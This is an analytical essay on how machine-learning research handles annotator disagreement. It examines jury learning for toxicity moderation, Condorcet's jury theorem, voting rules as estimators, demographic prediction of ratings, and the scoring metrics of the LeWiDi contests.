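Film services use similar networks to predict how much a viewer will like a film. Those networks can use other viewers' ratings of the same film, but nobody has rated a new comment. The jury learning network therefore has to rely on how the annotator rated other comments. Most annotators rated only 20, so the group embeddings help to compensate for the small number of ratings.

The software reaches a verdict in four steps:

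1. The developer sets the composition of the jury, such as six women and six men.
2. The software randomly picks annotators who fit the seats and predicts each one's rating.
3. It averages the twelve predictions. (For yes-or-no labels, it takes a majority vote.)
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for 100 juries and returns the median result, along with how often the juries reached a different decision.

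With so many random juries, the verdict will usually be close to the groups' average predicted ratings, weighted by their seats. Suppose the average prediction for a comment is 1.5 among women and 0.8 among men, and the platform removes comments that score 1 or more. A jury of three women and nine men gives 0.98, so the comment stays up. Replacing one man with a woman raises the score to 1.03, and the comment comes down. The software can search for such a "counterfactual jury", the one that reverses the verdict with the fewest changes in seats. Developers can also make the seats depend on the comment, for example by reserving six for women when a tweet contains the hashtag #metoo.

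Averaging the ratings is itself a choice about whose answers decide. If nine jurors rate a comment 0 and three rate it 4, the average is 1 and the comment comes down, whereas a majority vote would leave it up because three quarters of the jury found nothing wrong with it.

### How well the network predicts its jurors

Gordon and colleagues tested the network on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 new comments. A standard model, which makes the same prediction for every annotator, was off by 0.90 points on average. A version of the network given annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, and the full network by 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals. The standard model also did much worse for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), while the full network's errors for the two groups were almost equal (0.65 and 0.62).

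No comment had twelve ratings, so the researchers tested verdicts on 550 juries of ten people who had all rated the same comment. They compared the average of the ten actual ratings with the average of the ten predictions. The mean error was 0.27, versus 0.41 for the standard model. If the network's mistakes about different jurors were independent, averaging ten predictions should have reduced the error from 0.61 for a single juror to roughly 0.2. So some mistakes probably affect many jurors at once, and sampling more juries can't remove those.

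A network gets a perfect score on these tests by predicting exactly what each juror answered. The answers are raw ratings, not primary labels, so a careless click counts as much as a settled view. If all ten jurors mistake a quoted slur for an attack, the network must reproduce their mistake to score perfectly, because the tests don't measure whether the jury is right. Xu and Jurgens note a similar gap in wider research on annotator disagreement, where most fairness evaluations describe differences between groups without assessing which differences are acceptable.

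### What the moderators' juries changed

The researchers asked 18 moderators of Discord or Reddit communities to compose a jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed the juries of 16 of them. The moderators chose 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the dataset's composition implies, and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors. On average, their juries reached a different decision from the standard model on 13.6% of comments.

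We can't attribute all of that figure to the choice of jurors, because the comparison also switches models. The two models would presumably disagree about some comments even if the jury matched the dataset's composition. Running the new model with such a jury would show how many decisions changed because of the moderators' choices.

The changed decisions tended to be on divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about these comments and 37.2% about the others. If all the comments in each set were equally divisive, annotators would have split about 63/37 on the changed set and 75/25 on the rest. Close decisions are the easiest to reverse, whether the jury or the model changes.

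Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they had aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness. When they explained why some groups got more seats, seven mentioned relevant experience or knowledge and six mentioned marginalisation or historical harm. Of these two reasons, only experience or knowledge depends on there being a right answer.

### Procedural justice and expert jurors

Gordon and colleagues describe their method as a form of procedural justice. They make claims about the correctness of the process but do not guarantee fair outcomes. On this view, a verdict is acceptable because suitable people reached it in a suitable way, so there need not be a hidden fact about whether the comment is toxic.

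Yet the paper also justifies jury seats by expertise. It suggests that LGBTQ+ people may be better informed about transphobic comments than the general population, and that a developer may want to give more weight to doctors with particular training when doctors disagree about an MRI scan. The patient either has the condition or doesn't, and training matters because it helps doctors tell which. In another example, a jury that shares a patient's priorities about quality of life helps choose between treatments. These jurors contribute values, so there need not be a single right choice.

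The paper's abstract lists misinformation and medical diagnosis among the tasks where groups may have "irreconcilable disagreements about ground truth labels". The abstract of Gordon's doctoral thesis, *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement* (2023), instead mentions poster design and medical treatment, which suit the procedural view much better.

It is also hard to judge a procedure without looking at its results. Gordon and colleagues warn that racist jurors will produce a racist model, and suggest that people affected should be able to challenge the choice of jurors, as lawyers can in American courts. But calling a juror's answers racist requires a standard that doesn't come from the jury. In the paper's example scenario, the founder of a news-sharing site judges a jury by its verdicts when she keeps it partly because its decisions make more sense to her and her users.

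This makes it possible to choose jurors for the verdict they will give. Lawyers already try this, and in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy and Carlson (2026) found that software predicted mock jurors' verdicts better than professional jury consultants did. Their test case was about wrongful dismissal, and the predictions would be equally useful to a lawyer whether or not the dismissal was wrongful. A developer can likewise use a counterfactual jury to find which seats to change to get the opposite result. If a fair process is what justifies the verdict, the developer should settle the composition before seeing how the jury votes. Gordon and colleagues propose publishing the composition, which would at least let outsiders object.

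A more basic objection to the procedural defence is that the jurors never see the comment, and their votes are only predicted. Few people would accept an accurate forecast in place of an election, because taking part is some of what makes an election fair. Predicted jurors also can't discuss the case or change their minds. Predicted votes are less troubling if votes are only evidence of some further fact, since evidence can be indirect.

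### Condorcet's theorem: votes as evidence

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how good that evidence can be. His theorem is about a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Each juror independently picks the correct one with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. The probability that the majority of n jurors is right, for odd n, is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

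where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of n, and the sum runs over every k greater than n/2. With p = 0.6, a single juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of eleven about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. With p = 0.4, a majority of eleven is right only 25% of the time, and adding jurors makes it worse.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, write that the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems is that an objectively correct option exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the correct answer could even be a social fact, such as a standard people already share, as long as it doesn't depend on the vote itself. A platform's detailed guidelines could provide such a standard.

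Independence is harder to defend, because jurors see the same evidence and share many assumptions. Suppose 80% of comments are straightforward, and each juror judges them correctly with probability 0.7. The other 20% contain coded insults that most people miss, and each juror is right about these with probability 0.2. Each juror is right 60% of the time overall. But as the jury grows, its accuracy approaches 80% instead of 100%, because the majority vote of a large jury is almost always wrong about the coded insults.

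People who recognise the code could correct those mistakes, which is a good reason to give them seats, but that reason depends on their accuracy. The Encyclopedia reports that the best way to estimate the truth is to weight each vote by the voter's accuracy, with a negative weight for anyone who is right less than half the time. As a rule for sharing power, this would be unacceptable, because some people's votes would count towards the answer they opposed. Jury learning gives every seat the same weight, however accurate the juror is.

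The Encyclopedia also describes theorems in which each voter tries to identify what is correct for them, such as the option that serves their own interests. This fits a relativist's view of toxicity. The group's correct answer then depends on how we combine the individual answers. It could be the option that is correct for the most people, or the one with the greatest total value when some people have more at stake. These standards can give opposite answers for the jury with nine ratings of 0 and three of 4.

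### One voting rule, two justifications

The formula for combining votes can't show whether the person using it is looking for a hidden fact. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast the view of an election as a way to find a compromise between people who want different things with the view of it as a way to infer which candidate is really better from voters' imperfect judgements. They then ask which common voting rules also give the most likely truth under some model in which voters' errors are independent and follow the same pattern.

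In a vote between two options, if every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the option with more votes is always more likely to be correct. Someone who counts votes because everyone deserves an equal say will choose the same option.

The purpose of a vote matters more when there are three or more options. Condorcet thought the option that beats every other in head-to-head votes is the most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, explains that this isn't strictly true and that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate. In a Borda count, voters rank the options, and each option earns more points the higher it is ranked. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that every points-based rule of this type, including the Borda count, can give a best estimate of the truth.

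Some voting rules, including the Bucklin rule, can't be interpreted as the best estimate of a truth from votes with independent errors. If candidate A is the most likely truth given each of two batches of such votes, A must also be the most likely truth given both batches together. The Bucklin rule violates this requirement. It counts first choices, then first and second choices together, and so on until some candidate has the support of more than half the voters. Conitzer and Sandholm construct two groups of voters that each elect A under this rule but elect B when they vote together. If errors can be correlated in any way, however, every voting rule is the best estimate under some pattern of errors.

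*Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites the still more general result that a voting rule maximises voters' total utility, for some measure of utility, exactly when it gives the most likely truth under some model of error.

Jury learning averages the jurors' ratings, which can be justified in two ways. The average is the best estimate of a comment's true toxicity if each rating is that true value plus independent, normally distributed error. It is also the compromise with the smallest total squared distance from the ratings, and this justification doesn't assume that a true value exists. Finding out which justification a developer relies on requires asking how they chose the jurors and what would persuade them that a verdict was wrong.

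### How much demographic groups predict

Developers usually fill seats by group, so it matters whether group membership helps predict a person's answers. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on a sample of the same toxicity data, with 5,002 annotators and 22,360 comments. They took a network with a separate output for each annotator and added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The extra layers brought no statistically significant improvement and did no better than layers for random groups. For women, for example, the F1 score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with them, and 62.4 with random groups.

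This is consistent with the result from Gordon and colleagues, who compared their full network with one that had only group information, whereas Orlikowski and colleagues compared theirs with one that had only individual information. Both results suggest that a person's own past answers are a better guide than group information.

Jurors' groups can still affect a jury's verdict when they barely help to predict individual answers. Suppose 45% of women and 35% of men find a comment toxic. The best guess for any one person is "not toxic", whatever their gender. But the expected share of "toxic" votes is ten points higher on a jury of women than on a jury of men, which could reverse a close decision.

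A later study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), gives more reason for doubt. It trained the language model Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 annotators, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. For annotators in the training data, the model predicted ratings of new texts better when it was given their age, gender, race and education along with the text than when it was given the text alone. It did much better still with an ID number for each annotator, and adding demographics to the ID brought no further gain. For annotators not in the training data, demographics hardly helped.

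The likely explanation is that the model was using rare demographic profiles to identify individual annotators. The researchers found that demographics helped most for people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, and brought no consistent gain for people with common combinations. Identifying individuals this way may also have helped the group-only network in *Jury Learning*, which had several characteristics for each annotator and made predictions for people whose other ratings were in its training data. However, Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than IDs did, so the result may depend on the data and the type of model.

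In jury learning, a seat reserved for a Black woman goes to one of the Black women who annotated the dataset. The software may predict her answers fairly well, but there is little evidence that it could predict those of a Black woman who had never rated a comment. If the annotators are unrepresentative of their groups, the jury will be too.

Newer models keep the same target. The model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) predicted average ratings about as well as jury learning on toxicity and politeness, did significantly better on safety, and trained about twice as fast. Xu and Jurgens describe a different approach, NUTMEG, which infers a separate true label for each demographic group and estimates how competent the annotators are. It therefore treats truth as relative to a group, but a member who disagrees with the group's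 answer can still be mistaken.

### Juries of language models

Researchers have also begun to replace annotators with language models. The simplest way is to describe a person in the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person would. *Beyond Demographics* found that this worked poorly without training on real annotators' ratings, and that adding demographic details to the prompt had inconsistent effects.

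*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used this approach for controversial criminal cases, giving simulated jurors different profiles and showing them emotional statements by the defendant. The simulated jurors held on to early impressions, and their decisions often followed ideology or personal affinity. The paper notes that psychologists have found similar patterns in real jurors. These biases make the simulation more realistic but make the jurors' votes worse evidence of whether the defendant is guilty. The study did not simulate the discussion in which real jurors try to reach a unanimous verdict.

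Researchers do use other "juries" of language models to find a correct answer. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses software to pick the models predicted to be most reliable for each text, and counts each verdict as a success or a failure. The juries were less accurate on longer and more complex texts.

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, use the jury metaphor in almost the opposite way to Gordon and colleagues. They treat nine small language models as witnesses of unknown reliability and use a simple version of Dawid and Skene's method to estimate which ones to trust, without seeing any correct answers. A model with estimated reliability π gets the weight

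w = ln(π m / (1 − π))

where m is the number of competing answers besides the one it chose. With four answers to choose from, a reliability of 0.6 gives a weight of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.2 gives −0.29, so the less reliable model's vote counts against its own answer.

On 1,560 questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and science, this jury was right 76.9% of the time, about two percentage points more often than the best single model. Weights based on known answers did not do significantly better. The researchers could check this because the questions had an answer key. On contested comments, the same method would still produce a reliability score for every juror and might count some people's votes against them, but there would be no answer key to show whether those people had been wrong.

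## The Learning with Disagreements contests: scoring without a gold label

The organisers of a contest about contested labels have no answer key, but they must still decide in advance what would earn a perfect score. The Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) contests of 2021, 2023 and 2025 are therefore a good record of what researchers count as the right answer once they stop relying on gold labels. In each contest, the organisers gave every team the same training data and scored the teams' predictions for new items.

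### 2021: gold labels and soft labels side by side

The first contest, *SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), used five datasets: CIFAR-10H, the LabelMe photographs, tweets labelled for parts of speech, phrases labelled as referring to something new or already mentioned, and pairs of jokes. Each entry received an F1 score against the gold labels and a cross-entropy score against the soft labels.

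These two standards can conflict. The annotators' majority agrees with the gold label on 77% of the LabelMe photographs, so a network that reproduced the annotators' answers perfectly would miss almost a quarter of the gold labels.

For each pair of jokes, mostly puns, five people said which one they found funnier. No expert could supply a gold label for that. The organisers' own model had a cross-entropy of 0.728 on this task. Assuming they used natural logarithms, as they do elsewhere, this is slightly worse than answering 50/50 for every pair, which gives 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) whichever jokes people chose.

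More than 100 groups signed up, but only one, called UOR, submitted final predictions. It beat the organisers' models only on CIFAR-10H, with an F1 of 0.769 against their 0.698 and a cross-entropy of 0.827 against their 1.052. UOR had trained on majority votes, while the organisers' better model had trained on soft labels, so UOR's advantage presumably came from a stronger network and training procedure. A team could thus get the best soft score without keeping any disagreement in its training data.

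### 2023: cross-entropy decides the ranking

The second contest, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023), used only tasks that the organisers considered subjective: hate speech in tweets about Brexit, sexism in Arabic tweets, abuse of chatbots, and offensive tweets about American politics and Covid-19. They ranked teams by cross-entropy because "the existence of a 'truth' cannot be assumed", and reported F1 as extra information. Someone who thinks that every tweet either is or isn't hateful could accept this cautious reason, because it doesn't deny that a truth exists.

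Thirty teams submitted predictions. A team called Duxy came first, with a cross-entropy of 0.241 on the Brexit tweets, 0.470 on the Arabic tweets, 0.185 on the chatbot conversations and 0.472 on the offensive tweets. Duxy and the runner-up both trained on soft labels, but so did some of the worst teams.

Duxy did better on the offensive tweets than on the Arabic ones, though its cross-entropy was about the same on both. The lowest possible cross-entropy is the entropy of the annotators' own answers, which differs between datasets. Three people labelled each Arabic tweet and all agreed on 65% of them, so the minimum is about 0.22. Five people labelled each offensive tweet and all agreed on only 42%, so the minimum is about 0.34. If the test tweets resembled the rest, Duxy was about 0.25 above the minimum on the Arabic tweets and 0.13 above it on the offensive ones.

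Cross-entropy and F1 gave fairly similar rankings overall, but a few entries scored very differently on the two. On the Brexit tweets, the team Nitrogen_pump had the same F1 (84.2) as a baseline that labelled every tweet harmless, so it probably gave the same top label throughout. Its cross-entropy was 0.391 and the baseline's was 2.715, because the baseline assigned almost no probability to "hateful". On the Arabic tweets, two teams tied for the best F1 but came 14th on cross-entropy. They were good at picking the majority label but apparently predicted it with little confidence, since their cross-entropy of 0.666 is close to the score for answering 50/50 every time.

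The F1 scores also depended on some arbitrary gold labels. Three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people labelled the Brexit tweets. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate speech and the others did not. The organisers settled ties at random, so chance decided which group was "correct" about such a tweet. The soft label of 0.5 avoids this, but it doesn't show that the split was between the groups.

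On items where the annotators were most divided, the 14 best entries got the majority label wrong 46% of the time. An ideal model would do little better, because the majority in a small sample often differs from the majority in the population, as with the three-to-two votes behind ChaosNLI. If the population is split 60/40, a model that always predicted the population's majority view would miss the annotators' majority label on 40% of the tweets where five annotators split three to two.

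### What the soft scores reward

After 2023, the organisers replaced cross-entropy with other measures of distance. An example from the survey by Uma and colleagues helps to show how such measures differ. A crowd splits 80/20 between the first two of four labels. Model A moves some of the probability to a third label, while Model B puts all of it on the two labels nobody chose.

| | Crowd | Model A | Model B |
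|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0, 0, 0.8, 0.2 |
| Manhattan distance from the crowd | 0 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the crowd, in bits | 0 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Entropy, as a share of the maximum | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

(Uma and colleagues give 0.33 for Model A's divergence, which is the square root of the correct figure.)

The Manhattan distance is Σ |p − q|, the sum of the absolute differences between the annotators' shares and the model's probabilities. It runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the distribution error that Baan and colleagues use. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, M:

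JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Measured in bits, it ranges from 0 to 1, and it stays finite even when a model assigns zero probability to a label that an annotator chose. Both measures use the share of annotators who chose each label as the target, so both give Model B the worst possible score.

Entropy similarity measures how well a model matches the amount of disagreement among annotators. The analyst calculates the entropy of the annotators' labels and of the model's probabilities for every item, then takes the cosine between the two lists of entropies. Model B matches the crowd's entropy exactly, although it gives no probability to any label that the crowd chose. Uma and colleagues assume that the entropy of the labels shows how confusing annotators find an item. The measure could therefore interest someone who believes in a hidden fact and wants to know which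 items are difficult. But the cosine ignores scale, so a model with exactly half the annotators' entropy on every item would still get a perfect score of 1.

For ratings, the distance between answers also matters. The Wasserstein distance is the least "work" needed to turn one distribution into another, and *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) defines work as the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If everyone rates a reply 1 out of 6 for sarcasm, a model that predicts 2 has a Wasserstein distance of 1 and a model that predicts 6 has a distance of 5, but both have a Manhattan distance of 2. The Wasserstein distance assumes that every step on the scale is equally large and that a 3 from one annotator means the same as a 3 from another.

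### 2025: the distribution and each annotator's answer

Some teams in 2023 predicted each annotator's label separately, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran had proposed. One of them, iLab, argued that this keeps minority views from being lost in an average. iLab came 20th, but the contest gave no credit for predicting which annotators would disagree.

The third contest, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), dropped F1 and set two tasks. Teams predicted the label distribution for each item in Task A and each annotator's answer in Task B.

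A perfect score on Task B guarantees one on Task A, but not the other way round. Suppose Ann and Ben call a reply ironic while Cara and Dan don't. A model that predicts the opposite for all four gets the 50/50 split right but every person wrong. A milder version of this happened in the contest on the irony data, where one team predicted the distribution better than a simple baseline (0.466 against 0.518, lower is better) but got 41% of individual answers wrong, against the baseline's 32%.

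The organisers used four datasets:

- **Sarcasm**: about 7,000 replies to imagined situations, with ratings from 1 to 6.
- **Irony**: 18,778 exchanges from social media in nine languages, with about five yes-or-no labels each.
- **Paraphrase**: 500 pairs of questions that the same four people rated from −5 to 5 for similarity of meaning.
- **Inference**: the 500 sentence pairs from VariErr NLI, on which annotators could give more than one label.

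Task A used the Manhattan distance for irony and inference and the Wasserstein distance for the two rating scales. Task B used the error rate for irony and inference and, for the rating scales, the average distance from each person's answer as a share of the scale. This table gives the Task A score followed by the Task B score, and lower is better for both.

| | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
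|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 / 0.156 | 0.422 / 0.289 | 1.200 / 0.119 | 0.449 / 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 / 0.172 | 0.469 / 0.300 | 1.120 / 0.134 | 0.382 / 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.835 / 0.228 | 0.447 / 0.319 | 0.983 / 0.080 | 0.233 / 0.124 |
| Always the most frequent answer | 1.170 / 0.239 | 0.518 / 0.316 | 3.231 / 0.362 | 0.595 / 0.345 |

Opt-ICL came first in both tasks. It trained a language model on more than 40 other datasets in which annotators disagreed, trained it further on the contest's data, and then filled the prompt with as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic details made almost no difference. DeMeVa also gave language models examples of each person's labels. twinhter used a much smaller model but was the best at predicting individuals' labels on the two datasets with only four annotators.

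Predicting individual annotators' labels was hardest on the irony data, which has 506 annotators. Opt-ICL was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gives the most common label. No other team did significantly better than the baseline.

The Wasserstein distance was useful for ratings on which people took opposite sides. The four annotators rated the pair "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" at −3, −1, 4 and 5. A model that predicted a compromise of 1 for everyone would be at a distance of 3.25. A model that predicted −2 for half of them and 4 for the other half would be at 0.75, although it matched only one of the four ratings exactly. But Leonardelli and colleagues note that the largest possible distance depends on the scale, so scores on different datasets aren't comparable.

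In two of the datasets, a perfect score could also require a system to reproduce mistakes. The inference data contain the labels from VariErr's first round, so a system had to predict labels that annotators later rejected as errors. The sarcasm dataset has a plausible hidden fact, because the writers of the replies rated their own sarcasm, but the contest's scoring gives that rating no special status. If a writer was being sarcastic and no other rater noticed, a system would lose marks for labeling the reply as sarcastic.

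### Sampling error in the target

Suppose 60% of a population would call a reply ironic, and a model predicts exactly 60%. If five people are drawn at random, the chance that exactly three call it ironic is only 35%. In every other case the model gets an imperfect score, although it is right about the population. The expected Manhattan distance between its prediction and the annotators' label distribution is 0.33 with five annotators and 0.08 with a hundred.

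Noise therefore returns as sampling error. The share among five annotators is only an estimate of the share in the population, and the error shrinks as more people answer. Soft scores thus also assume a hidden fact, but it is about how people would answer rather than whether the reply is ironic. This fact is much easier to believe in, since asking everybody would reveal it. Xu and Jurgens make the assumption explicit by defining the target as the distribution that the population would be expected to produce.

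An organiser could avoid this assumption by defining the target as only these five people's answers. There would then be no sampling error, but the score would not measure how well a model predicts anyone else's answers. It would also be hard to explain why a hundred annotators are better than five.

With so few annotators, the choice of metric can determine whether a model scores better by predicting a minority view or by leaving it out. Suppose 90% of people would call a reply ironic and five people label it. The expected Manhattan distance is 0.24 for a model that predicts 90/10 and 0.20 for one that predicts 100/0. The second model scores better because all five annotators will call the reply ironic more often than not. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its expected value is lowest at the true population share, however many people label the reply.

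The organisers had reasons for abandoning cross-entropy. They cite a 2024 assessment of soft metrics by Rizzi and colleagues, which found that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively and that the Manhattan distance is more suitable for yes-or-no labels. If four of five annotators call a reply ironic, predictions of 0.6 and 1 are equally far from their share of 0.8. But the cross-entropy is 0.59 for the first prediction and infinite for the other. That penalty looks excessive for a small error, yet it also discourages models from ruling out a minority view. (Rizzi and colleagues had reservations about all the metrics they examined when there are more than two labels.)

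The three leading teams in 2025 avoided some of the sampling error by predicting each annotator's answer and adding up the results. This let them target the people who had labelled an item instead of the whole population, which may partly explain why they did well on Task A. It worked because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, and Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the contest didn't test predictions for new people. Task B has a similar sampling problem within each person, because even the best prediction of a wavering annotator's answer will sometimes be wrong.

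### Fuzzy sets and emotion labels

Kurniawan and colleagues wanted a soft score that is easier to interpret, and borrowed one from research on satellite images. A patch of such an image may be partly land and partly water, so researchers in that field treat the categories as fuzzy sets, to which a thing can belong to some degree. Soft accuracy adds up the overlap between the annotators' shares and the model's probabilities, and averages it over the N items:

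soft accuracy = (1/N) Σ min(p, q)

In the example with four labels, Model A scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and Model B scores 0. When each annotator gives one label, soft accuracy equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance, so it ranks models in the same order and has the same flaw with small minorities. A soft version of F1 gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

The formula works equally well for satellite images and toxic comments, but the numbers mean different things. A patch of an image can be 60% water whatever anyone thinks, whereas a comment that 60% of annotators call toxic isn't necessarily toxic to degree 0.6. Kurniawan and colleagues call the annotators' share the "true human judgement", which treats the sample of annotators as if it were the whole population.

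They tested six metrics and 14 training methods on six datasets. Soft accuracy agreed best with people's preferences between models' predictions, but the agreement was modest. Training a model directly to maximise the new scores worked less well than training on soft labels or individual annotations. But a team in the 2025 contest that trained on the Manhattan distance tied for first place on the irony data.

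A soft score also requires researchers to decide what counts as an answer. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026), three people labelled the emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One labelled only 184 sentences and left most of the rest blank, without selecting the "no emotion" option. Ohman and Koufakou attributed this to a lack of engagement and treated the blanks as missing data. So if this annotator left a sentence blank and the other two both chose "fear", the soft label for fear was 1. Counting the blank as a "no" would have made it 0.67.

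Treating this annotator's blanks as missing made a large difference to measured agreement. The average F1 across emotions between this annotator and one of the others was 0.08 when blanks counted as "no" and 0.39 on the sentences this annotator had labelled. The decision is sensible, but the researchers had to make this judgement about error before they could calculate any label distribution.

Their hard labels are also unusual, because an emotion counts as present if even one annotator chose it. Hard evaluation therefore doesn't have to favour the majority, although in most projects it does.

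### Beyond matching the distribution

Khurana and colleagues argue that predicting people's answers is only part of what a model should do. They propose seven requirements. The model should:

1. recognise when an item needs subjective treatment;
2. recognise whether it is ambiguous, polyphonic or both;
3. recognise why;
4. predict the differing answers accurately;
5. match how common each answer is;
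6. represent every perspective, including those of minorities;
7. convey them without overwhelming the user.

Most of the 64 papers they reviewed focused on accurate prediction. Only one explicitly tested whether a model could recognise why an item was subjective, and none explicitly tested whether it could recognise the type of subjectivity or convey it well to a user. The LeWiDi scores have the same gap. If half of the annotators call a comment hateful, a model that predicts a 50/50 split gets full marks, regardless of whether the annotators disagree about who the comment refers to or about whether that group can be a target of hate speech. More context might settle the first disagreement but not the second.

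The first requirement reintroduces a single correct answer for some items. Khurana and colleagues say a model can give the ground truth directly when an item is "monophonic", which they define both as unanimity and as having a single valid answer. An item can meet one definition without meeting the other, as the blurred photographs in CIFAR-10H show. To test this requirement, somebody would have to decide which items have a correct answer, and they couldn't tell from the label distribution.

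The requirements can also conflict. Khurana and colleagues point out that listing every perspective may overload a user. A model can also closely match the frequency of opinions while failing to represent a minority. If 5% of people hold a view, a model that omits it and assigns all the probability to the views of the other 95% can be at a Manhattan distance of only 0.1 from the population, on a scale that goes up to 2.

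## What evidence could tell noise from the absence of a fact

The share of annotators who chose each label can't show whether an item has a correct answer. Other evidence might, such as who agrees with whom or whether annotators change their labels when asked again. A second peak in the ratings can indicate that annotators fall into groups. Chew and colleagues propose a rule for deciding whether a task has one shared truth or a separate truth for each annotator.

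### Item, annotator or both

Their framework splits the error in a label into three parts:

ε_ijt = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here β_j is the difficulty of item j. For example, "Oh, that's just perfect" is difficult for everyone because it may be sincere or sarcastic. The term ρ_i is a lasting tendency of annotator i, and σ_ijt is a lapse on one occasion. If truth varies by person, the item–annotator difference δ_ij is part of what is true for that person rather than error.

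Labels alone can't separate all these parts. An annotator who always marks "Whatever you say, boss" as inoffensive may have missed the sarcasm, which is an error (ρ), or may not mind sarcasm, which is a point of view (δ). Chew and colleagues try to tell the two apart by having annotators review their own labels, but an annotator who missed the sarcasm once may well miss it again.

On the 500 sentence pairs from VariErr NLI, the main source of variation in error rates depended on how error was defined. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, error rates varied more between sentence pairs (a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds) than between the four annotators (0.30). When an error meant a label that its own annotator later rejected, error rates varied far more between annotators (1.19) than between sentence pairs (0.05). In the model for this second definition, a typical annotator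 rejects about 7% of their own labels, and one a standard deviation above average rejects 21%.

Chew and colleagues conclude from the second analysis that disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between annotators. But the analysis measures how often people reject their own reasons, so two annotators who disagreed about every pair and never changed their minds would both have an error rate of zero.

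The evidence for occasional lapses is even weaker. No annotator labelled the same pair twice from scratch, so the researchers scored each label under two definitions of error and treated the scores as two "trials". Differences between the trials therefore reflect the change in scoring rule, not lapses of attention.

The rule for choosing between one truth and several uses the review round, in which all four annotators judged every explanation. Approval should depend mainly on the sentence pair if there is one shared truth, because some pairs are hard for everybody. If each person has their own truth, approval should depend mainly on who wrote the explanation and on the pairing of writer and judge, because like-minded people approve each other's explanations.

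| Source of variation in approval | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pair | 0.94 | 17% |
| Judge | 1.16 | 21% |
| Writer | 0.02 | under 1% |
| Pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 | 4% |
| Unexplained | 3.29 | 58% |

(The unexplained variance is π²/3, the fixed amount that a logistic model attributes to chance.)

Chew and colleagues decide in favour of individual truths, but these figures don't fit their rule. Writers and pairings together account for only about a quarter as much variance as sentence pairs. The largest estimate is for judges, and it reflects strictness. A typical judge approves a typical explanation 91% of the time, and one a standard deviation stricter approves it 76% of the time. Being strict with everyone isn't a view about what particular sentences mean. In four of the 16 pairings, annotators judge their own explanations, so some of the pairing variance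 may come from people approving their own.

A more basic problem is that no result would count as evidence that a sentence pair has no correct answer. If some pairs had none, explanations for them would probably get mixed verdicts. That would raise the variance between pairs, which the rule treats as a sign of one shared truth. Large differences between annotators wouldn't be clear evidence either, since Dawid and Skene's model would treat them as different error rates. Chew and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut, such as judging by how many words the sentences have in common, and that a split may be between specialists and novices. They describe their diagnostic as evidence for human label variation, not proof of it.

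It also matters whether researchers break down the variance in scores or the disagreement between raters. Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, had students score survey answers about COVID-19 against official health guidance. The question accounted for 33.7% of the variance in scores and the rater for 1.1%, and the researchers concluded that the questions drive disagreement more than the raters do. But if every rater gave full marks to all answers about vaccines and half marks to all answers about masks, the question would account for all the variance even though the raters never disagreed.

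### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists have a similar problem when informants disagree about their own culture, because there is no answer key to check their answers against. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed cultural consensus theory to estimate both the answer key and each informant's knowledge of it. Before relying on the estimates, researchers check whether a single key could explain who agrees with whom.

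The model assumes that one key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that all questions are equally hard. Person i knows the answer to a question with probability D_i, called their competence, and otherwise guesses among L options. If M_ij is the share of questions on which i and j give the same answer, then correcting for lucky guesses gives

(L × M_ij − 1) / (L − 1) = D_i × D_j

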